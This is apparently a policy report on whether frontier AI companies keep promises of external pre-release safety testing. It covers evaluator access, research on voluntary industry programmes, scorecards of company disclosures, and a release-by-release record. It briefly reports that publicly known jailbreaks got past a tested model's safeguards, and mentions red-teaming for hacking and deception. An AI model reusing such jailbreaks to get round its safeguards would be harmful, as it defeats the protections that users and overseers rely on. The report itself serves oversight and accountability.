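- **Transparent methods.** Others can see how the evaluation worked.

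Companies probably neglect the condition on autonomy most in their promises. A company could give testers a month, unlimited queries and a model without safeguards, but the testing would hardly be independent if the company also insisted on approving every test and editing the report.

People can disagree about what counts as "enough" computing power or "long enough", and the EU code's 20 business days is one of the few published numbers to compare a test's length with. Still, testers can cite AEF-1 when a company offers poor terms. SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks, follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every assessment, and it has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tester publishes its conditions in this way and keeps to them, readers can infer roughly what access it had from the fact that it took the job.

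Companies describe outside testing more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, says third-party assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, make its methods more robust and supplement its expertise. It recommends that these assessments be "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate", which seems to let companies decide when that is. These purposes also suit a company that wants help with its own assessment, but an outsider deciding whether to believe the company needs more, especially a tester who can choose questions the company may not welcome.

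Some proposals go well beyond AEF-1's minimum. Draft EU rules list the access that the European Commission could demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports this access because some risks don't show up when testers can only send queries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggle to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. METR piloted the first assessment with that kind of access in March 2026.

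There is no agreement yet on which of these levels a promise should require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on protocols, the scope of external assessments, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. It also identified depth of access as a central difficulty.

It may be better to ask what a particular test was enough to show. Two days with the release version can be enough to show that a jailbreak works, because one success proves it, but not nearly enough to show that no jailbreak works. Short, shallow tests are therefore most misleading when they find nothing, which is also when a company is most likely to advertise them. Even tests with good access have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside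 the specific settings of the test.

Testers can say whether their access was adequate, but they have reasons not to criticize the companies. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. A tester's silence is therefore only weak evidence that its access was adequate, though a public complaint is strong evidence of a problem.

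### Would the company have done it anyway?

A company can meet the first five measures without the promise having had any effect. In the invented example, the institute tested four of eight in-scope models before launch. If the company would have had those four tested anyway, the promise changed nothing. If it would have had none tested, the promise produced all four tests. The effect of the promise is

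**coverage with the promise − coverage without it**

and an outsider can at best observe the first number. The second is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the company never promised anything.

Companies can rank differently when judged by how much a promise changed their behavior rather than by whether they kept it. A company that had always invited outside testers might keep its promise perfectly, but the promise would deserve no credit for the testing. Another company might promise to have every model tested by outsiders and go from 0% to 50%. It would have broken its promise but changed far more because of it. A government deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises should care more about that change than about whether companies keep their word.

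Researchers have dealt with this problem in other industries by comparing companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that did not. One of the best tests comes from the chemical industry.

### The chemical industry's experience

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All members had to accept its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to run programmes to reduce pollution but not how much to reduce it. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify these assessments. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

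King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could measure pollution because US law required plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

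They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic matters much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business, and subtracted that from its actual pollution:

**relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions**

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. The authors averaged the scores across each firm's plants, giving bigger plants more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

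Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each firm with itself over time, but this was a weak test because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

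Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The comparison with non-members made it doubtful that Responsible Care caused the drop, though anyone who saw only the total might have credited it. However, the researchers suggested that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

The result for accidents was different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore used regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether a firm joined but, they argued, not how many accidents its plants had. They estimated that the programme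 prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3% from an implied rate of about 4.3 without it.

They also tried matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that seemed equally likely to belong to the programme. The estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Both methods found a benefit, and even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year. But the two estimates differ so much that it is hard to know how much credit to give the programme.

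The same two economists also studied pollution from 3,278 plants over the same years. They found that participating firms' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by other firms, while pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The programme thus seems to have reduced accidents but increased pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, while a slow leak mostly goes unnoticed. If so, companies may put their effort into preventing whatever threatens their shared reputation.

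From 2005, Responsible Care required companies to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants. They compared the change at participating plants after 2005 with the change at other plants and also found no significant effect. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect, particularly for accidents, which are uncommon. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an outside check will improve what a company does.

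Research on other environmental programmes has found broadly similar results. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviews the studies in leading management journals and concludes that voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to bring significant improvement, while mandatory rules usually have a strong positive effect. Companies that joined voluntary programmes early often improved, but the studies suggested that this had more to do with their earlier records than with their membership. Those that joined late mainly wanted the legitimacy. The most widely studied standard, ISO 14001, sets out how a company should manage its environmental impact, and more than 300,000 firms had adopted it by 2018. In most studies, certified plants polluted about as much as uncertified ones, or more.

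The review does not show that voluntary programmes are useless. It criticises the research for studying one programme at a time, when companies face several voluntary and mandatory pressures at once, and it reports that managers do more when they expect stricter rules. King and Lenox mention a voluntary scheme in the US nuclear power industry that seems to have worked much better. It involved few companies and had the nuclear regulator's backing. In one case the industry body passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". AI testing institutes fall short of that standard because they have only some of the information and cannot impose sanctions.

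### Why the same comparison is hard for AI

King and Lenox could compare more than 100 members with well over 1,000 non-members, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Nearly all the leading ones have signed at least one of the promises. Companies that signed none tend to differ in other important ways, such as their size, their home country or how capable their models are. If a small developer that signed nothing has fewer tests than OpenAI, not signing is only one of many possible reasons.

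Harmful outcomes are also too rare to show whether a company kept its testing promise. King and Lenox did not use accidents to measure performance because, even in the chemical industry, they happened too seldom to reveal much about a firm. Voluntary AI testing is meant to prevent events such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, which should be far rarer than a chemical spill.

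An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose six companies have their models tested and six do not. Each untested company has a 2% chance of a catastrophe in any year, and testing halves that to 1%. After five years, the most likely result is that neither group has had a catastrophe, which has about a 40% chance of happening. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 company-years of data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With six companies per group, that would take almost 400 years.

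Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but AI has no equivalent of the US register of toxic emissions. King and Lenox wrote that their study covered one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that such a study would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

Benefits can also spread to companies that made no promise. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its programme. Something similar could happen in AI if testers discovered a new kind of jailbreak in one company's model and every company then defended against it. The promise would have made all the models safer, but comparing companies that made it with those that didn't would show no difference.

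Researchers can more realistically study whether promises change testing than whether they prevent disasters. One way is to compare companies that signed agreements with CAISI at different times. OpenAI and Anthropic signed 21 months before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did. If CAISI tested far more models from the first two companies than from the other three during those months, and the gap closed after the others signed, the agreements probably increased testing. The evidence would be limited because there are only five companies and they chose when to sign. CAISI would also have to release the list of models it tested.

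Comparing models just inside and just outside a promise's scope can also help show whether the promise affects what a company does. If the company sends every in-scope model to outside testers but skips a nearly identical one that falls just below the threshold, the promise is probably affecting its behaviour. If it sends that one too, it may have wanted the tests anyway. The comparison works only near the threshold, since a company has good reasons to test a much weaker model less.

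The most direct evidence is inside the companies. A launch plan written before a promise might set aside no time for outside testing, while the first plan written after it sets aside three weeks. Emails might show that executives wanted to skip a test and someone stopped them by pointing to the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did for each part of it and whether they changed anything as a result. Companies would have an incentive to flatter themselves, so the report would be much more convincing if it included dated plans from before and after the promise.

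## Scorecards built from companies' public statements

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal plans, so several groups have scored companies on their published system cards, safety frameworks, policy pages and blog posts. These scores show quite well what companies are willing to put in writing, but much less about whether outsiders tested a particular model before its release.

### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

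Wang and colleagues made the most thorough scorecard for the White House commitments. It covers 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the text, and assigned 480 scores in all. A company got a point if its public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. News reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count. Two team members scored every indicator separately, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

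The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points. These scores are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, and some are certainly out of date.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. If so, a high score may partly reflect how easy the promises were for a company to keep.

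### Did outsiders test the models?

Two of the 30 indicators matter most for external testing. The first is external red-teaming, for which 8 of the 16 companies got the point. To get it, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to outside red-teaming, including what the outsiders did, and distinguish it from internal work. A bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, did not qualify. The exercise did not have to happen before release, and a single exercise was enough, although the companies had promised red-teaming for all major releases in scope.

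The eight were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. The appendix gives a reason for each score. For Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, the only reason is that they took part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Cohere's flagship model (Command R+), Nvidia's (Nemotron-4 340B) and Stability AI's (Stable Diffusion 3.5) came out in 2024, so nobody could have tested them at the event. Taking part shows that a company once let outsiders attack one of its models, but it is almost no evidence of whether the company tested later ones.

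Four other companies claimed to have used outsiders but got no point because they gave too little detail. Apple described red-teaming projects with internal and external participants. IBM had a third-party company red-team its Granite model, Inflection commissioned outside experts, and Salesforce reported two external exercises. Microsoft was more ambiguous because it described building up external red-teaming capacity but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its own models.

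The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the rule, and the same documents can support 25%, 50% or 75%. If every claim of outside red-teaming counts, 12 of the 16 companies pass. If the 2023 event alone is not enough, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI pass.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for the other indicator, information sharing with governments. Wang and colleagues required a sustained arrangement for sharing non-public information about risks, capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. Procurement contracts and appearances before the Senate did not qualify. Membership of CAISI's consortium, which all 16 companies had joined, did not qualify either, because there was no evidence that they shared non-public information through it.

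OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for keeping a promise because of their August 2024 agreements with CAISI. The source for both is NIST's announcement, which showed that the companies had agreed to give CAISI access, but not that CAISI had received a model.

Some of the zeros are doubtful too. Google got no point for sharing information with governments, but UK AISI, in a review of its first year, named Google DeepMind among the companies it had worked with to test models. The scoring rules favoured companies' statements over testers' statements, even though a tester's confirmation is better evidence of access than a company's press release. Google and Microsoft would probably both get the point today, since they signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026.

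Neither indicator can show what share of a company's models were tested. For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues looked at one flagship per company. For Google they used Gemini 1.0, which was about a year old by the end of 2024. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model of its own, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's much more capable models. A company that had its flagship tested thoroughly would get the same score even if it released five other models with no outside testing.

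### What a zero means

A zero means the search did not find enough public evidence. A company that gives a government institute six weeks with every new model but publishes nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that refuses all outside testing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and have said they support transparency. They also argue that the rule makes comparisons fairer, since each company controls its own score. These are good reasons to score companies on transparency, but the score does not measure their testing.

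The scores can also be too generous. Companies received credit for constructive steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

Then there is the question of whether two people reading the same documents would reach the same score. The two raters agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the authors describe as substantial agreement. But two people answering yes or no at random would often agree too. The paper does not give each rater's separate total, so assume that each awarded a point about 53% of the time, in line with the final average. They would then agree by luck on

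**0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50**

or about half the scores. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

**(0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51**

Researchers usually call a kappa of about 0.5 "moderate" agreement. The raters disagreed on 117 scores, or about seven per company. The team discussed these disagreements before settling the final scores, which should therefore be more reliable. Still, given that much initial disagreement, OpenAI's lead of one indicator (3.3 percentage points) over Anthropic is far too small to mean anything. Rater disagreement could not plausibly account for its 21-indicator lead over Apple.

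Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. One indicator required red-teaming to cover every risk listed in the text, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. Google did not, because its tests did not cover the effects of a model's use of tools. The written reason for Anthropic's point lists national security, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and trust and safety, but does not mention tools. Anthropic may well have tested for the effects of tool use, but the stated reason does not establish that it did.

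Some points also don't reflect conduct, because companies received them for promises that did not apply to them. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so they automatically got all four points for watermarking. Palantir got those four plus three more for protecting model weights, because the authors did not consider it a frontier developer. Together, these made up half of its 14 points in the appendix.

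Palantir also seems to explain why the paper gives two average scores for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, both of which remain in the published conference version. Five companies earned eight of the 48 points available across all 16 companies, or 16.7%, and adding Palantir's three automatic points brings the total to 11, or 22.9%. Either way of counting would be defensible, but the paper uses both. The same inconsistency affects Palantir's own total, which is 36.7% in the text, although its points in the appendix add up to 46.7%.

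Both figures are poor estimates of how well companies protect their weights, because security is the area where they have the most reason to stay quiet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study as finding that companies had "inconsistently fulfilled" earlier voluntary commitments, with the most commitment to measures such as watermarking and the least to protecting model weights. The description matches Wang's results, but it presents a score for what companies had disclosed as a finding about what they had done.

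### What the companies said

At least eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by releasing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting instead, because they counted information sharing only if it went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, but had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

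Anthropic went further than most companies by publishing a page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. The researchers recommend the format to other companies, but note that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met any standard other than its own.

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories directly and asked outside researchers for comment. All the companies except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of technical work, including red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research. She found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

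Asking companies directly can reveal work they never published, which a search would miss. But the answers were brief, and the companies had good reason to present themselves well. Heikkilä's review therefore mainly records what companies claimed, with some expert opinion on the claims. The later scorecard's conclusions were broadly similar and based on a different kind of evidence, which makes the pattern more believable, although both kinds of evidence probably reflect the same company activities.

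### The Seoul promises on paper

It is much easier to check whether companies kept their central Seoul promise, which was to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. For this one promise, public information is enough to show whether a company did what it said, because what it promised was a public document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, ran a tracker of the Seoul commitments that month.

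By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul but are not on that paper's list of companies with frameworks.

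According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of these 12 frameworks in 2025, so the total does not show how many companies met the deadline. xAI first published a draft with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. A tracker that records only whether a company has published a framework would give xAI a full score.

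Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the text of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with higher scores for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

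Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding, and the low totals reflect how much less the companies had promised than operators in other dangerous industries would be expected to, rather than broken promises.

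The criteria about outsiders produced some of the lowest scores:

- **Freedom to report.** No company committed itself to not interfering with the findings of external evaluations. All 12 scored 0%.
- **Checks on safeguards against misuse.** OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, were the only ones to describe outside verification that these safeguards were good enough. Both left themselves the choice of whether to do it and scored 25%.
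- **Checks on security.** Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to describe a substantial process for outsiders to verify their protection of model weights, and each scored 25%. Anthropic mentioned planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory.

The zero score for freedom to report is probably the most important result for anyone interested in testing. A company could give evaluators excellent access and then pressure them to soften their report without breaking any commitment in its framework.

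These scores measure only written promises. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company that made ambitious commitments and ignored them would score higher than one that did good work without promising it in writing. They cite Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also didn't judge the quality of the promised processes, so a company could score well for committing to a third-party audit and then choose an incompetent auditor.

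Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that readers can check them, but the result is still awkward. The scores are also becoming outdated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had assessed, and the new one weakened its commitment to pause development.

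### An index with a question about testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest of these scorecards to measuring what companies actually do. Its latest edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to 3 June. One indicator is whether independent, unaffiliated experts get "meaningful access" to test a model before its public release. This is almost exactly what a scorecard on pre-release testing should measure, and neither Wang's indicators nor the study of safety frameworks included it in that form.

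However, the index does not grade this indicator separately. It belongs to a section on risk assessment, with five others: the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tries to draw those capabilities out, uplift studies, independent review of its evaluations, and bug bounties. Experts from a panel of seven read the evidence, decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and gave each company one grade for the whole section. The institute then averaged their grades.

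Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) each got an F. Two companies can get the same grade for different reasons, so the grades don't show which company lets in more outside testers. Reviewers praised OpenAI for its range of outside testing, while one reviewer said Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Anthropic presumably got the same grade as OpenAI because of its strong internal tests for autonomy and deception.

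The written comments are more informative. Reviewers found that almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid their outside testers, which limited the testers' independence. Other companies revealed little about whether testers were free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how external testing related to internal use of the model, and it disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of "broad internal use". The testing may still have come before the public release, so OpenAI could have kept its promise even though its staff used the model before outsiders had finished testing it.

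To supplement public documents, the Future of Life Institute sent each company a 35-question survey, including six questions on external testing before release. This year it also asked about financial and commercial ties between companies and their testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios also reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition. This time it fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it on other grounds, so it is hard to know how much its failure to reply contributed to the fall.

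The Future of Life Institute says that it focused on assessments companies had carried out, not on commitments, which makes its scorecard the only one of these to look mainly at what companies did. But most of the evidence still comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify their claims, had to assume that official reports were true, and struggled to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. Its grades are therefore best understood as expert opinions of what companies say they did.

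The institute also has its own views to promote. Under information sharing, it assesses companies on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline both and still have every model tested. These indicators do not affect the risk assessment grade, but they can affect the overall grade, which is the one most people will see.

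### Where the scorecards agree

The table compares the main reviews. "Disclosed conduct" means what companies say they did.

| Review | Evidence up to | What it measures | Result | On outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | July 2024 | Companies' claims, with expert comment | No scores | Evidence of some red-teaming |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | Disclosures | 13% to 83% | 8 of 16 companies credited with external red-teaming |
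| Count of Seoul frameworks | Late 2025 | Whether a promised document exists | 12 of 20 published | Not covered |
| Stelling and colleagues | Late 2025 | Written promises | 8% to 34% | No promise of non-interference with external findings |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Disclosed conduct, judged by experts | F to C+ | Almost no truly independent review |

The two studies' percentages measure different things. OpenAI's 83% is the share of White House indicators with public evidence, and its 33% is a mark against an ideal framework, so the drop does not mean that OpenAI got worse between 2024 and 2025. The rankings are easier to compare. For the eight companies in both studies, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both, and Nvidia and Cohere the bottom two. The Future of Life Institute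 also ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

The same companies lead all three scorecards. They may take more care, or they may employ more people to write about it, and the evidence so far doesn't show which. Stelling and colleagues read only one framework per company, which partly offset the advantage larger companies get from publishing more. But a company with a large policy team probably also writes a better framework. The three scorecards are therefore weaker evidence of greater care than three independent inspections would be.

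The scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while Google's used looser wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considered safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. On this evidence, Google had done more than Meta, or at least published more about what it did, even though Meta had promised slightly more.

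The scorecards agree most clearly that outside checks are weak. In Wang's study, companies averaged only 34% on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. None of the 12 frameworks protects evaluators' findings from interference, and the expert panel found hardly any independent review. The companies could easily have improved all three results by publishing a policy or a tester's terms of access, so their silence is somewhat more suspicious here than on security. But none of the scorecards lists every model a company released and marks which ones outsiders tested before release, and without such a list nobody can calculate the share tested.

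## The record of individual model releases

Anyone who wants to know which releases outsiders tested has to piece together a list from system cards, testers' statements and press reports. The list has many gaps, and some of its most informative entries are known only because somebody complained.

### The first tests, in 2024

Politico reported that in spring 2024 UK AISI was still waiting for three of four major developers to provide the access that many people thought they had promised at Bletchley. In May, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first published results, which came from models that were already publicly available. Staff had tested them in April on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action. The choice of public models fits Politico's account but doesn't prove it, since the institute could have tested unreleased models and kept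 the results private.

Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested an upgraded version before its release in October and published their report in November. CAISI found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In December the two institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model CAISI used for comparison solved 35%.

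The institutes published both reports after the models were released, and warned in each that they had limited time and resources for testing. The reports are still among the best evidence in the record because the testers wrote them, so readers could learn which model the institutes had tested, that they had tested it before release, and how it scored without relying on the company's word.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

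On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, without publishing anything about safety testing. The model was arguably the most capable that any company had released, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

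The companies' White House promise to report on significant public releases has no exception for experimental models, and a model that anyone can use for free is a public release even if it is labeled experimental.

Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, it had still not published a model card. Google said the tests included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Its own staff carry out both kinds, but those who do assurance evaluations are outside the development team. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had been involved.

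Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. It then told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, worried that this could leave out versions that Google fine-tunes for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Like Google, OpenAI decided for itself which releases needed a safety report, and the same month it published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

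In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told Time magazine that UK AISI had received the model only after the March release.

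The letter's complaint about reporting was correct, because Google launched the model without publishing the account of outsiders' role that it had promised at Seoul. The charge that Google skipped a promised test is weaker, because nothing in the Seoul text entitled UK AISI to test the model, and the three private firms may have tested it before release.

Google has become more open since then, though slowly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3, and set up a research partnership with UK AISI. The safety report for Gemini 3, published a month earlier, had not named the external testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, saw no reason to withhold the names. He argued that known testers should at least be able to confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full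 reports take longer.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The public had no results to check this against. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

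xAI now publishes more, but it still says little about outside testing. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026) reports that third-party evaluators had an early snapshot of the model to test its refusal policy, but doesn't name them. This testing was probably much narrower than the tests government institutes run on versions with reduced safeguards.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said the earlier versions it gave testers were basically identical to the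 ones it launched.

METR supported part of the complaint. In its findings on OpenAI's o3, published that month, it said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around it, so o3 might be more capable than the tests had shown.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) has the best figures for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5. The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. The testers included CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's AI red team. CAISI and UK AISI both examined hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is only loosely an outsider. Evaluators worked with early versions of the model, and OpenAI offered access to a "helpful-only" version.

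The tester with the longest access to GPT-5 had three weeks, so it would have been unfair to describe that access as lasting "days". The depth of access was also good. But three weeks is still less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and the other testers may have had much less time.

### The main releases of 2026

The table lists the year's leading releases. A dash means that a point is unclear from the sources named here, though the company's full documentation may clarify it.

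| Release | Outside testers | Access before release | How long | Version tested | Findings public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April) | UK AISI | – | – | – | Yes, from UK AISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | UK AISI | – | – | Mythos 5 | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR and an unnamed partner; not UK AISI | Apparently | – | Mythos 5.1, for the unnamed partner | At least one, in the system card |
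| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design | Yes | – | The underlying model; an early version for METR | METR's and UK AISI's, in the system card |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Yes | – | No proper test of the final safeguards | In part |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Apparently | About three days for Apollo, by one account | – | In summary |
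| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (September, limited) | US government, UK AISI | Before wide release for the US; unclear for the UK | – | – | Google's report has sections on external testing |
| Meta, Muse Spark (April) | Apollo Research | Yes | – | Near-launch version | In summary |
| Meta, Muse Wonder (October) | Not stated in the launch announcement | – | – | – | Full safety report promised "soon" |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April) | Unnamed | Yes | – | Early snapshot | – |
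| xAI, Grok 4.7 (September) | – | – | – | – | – |

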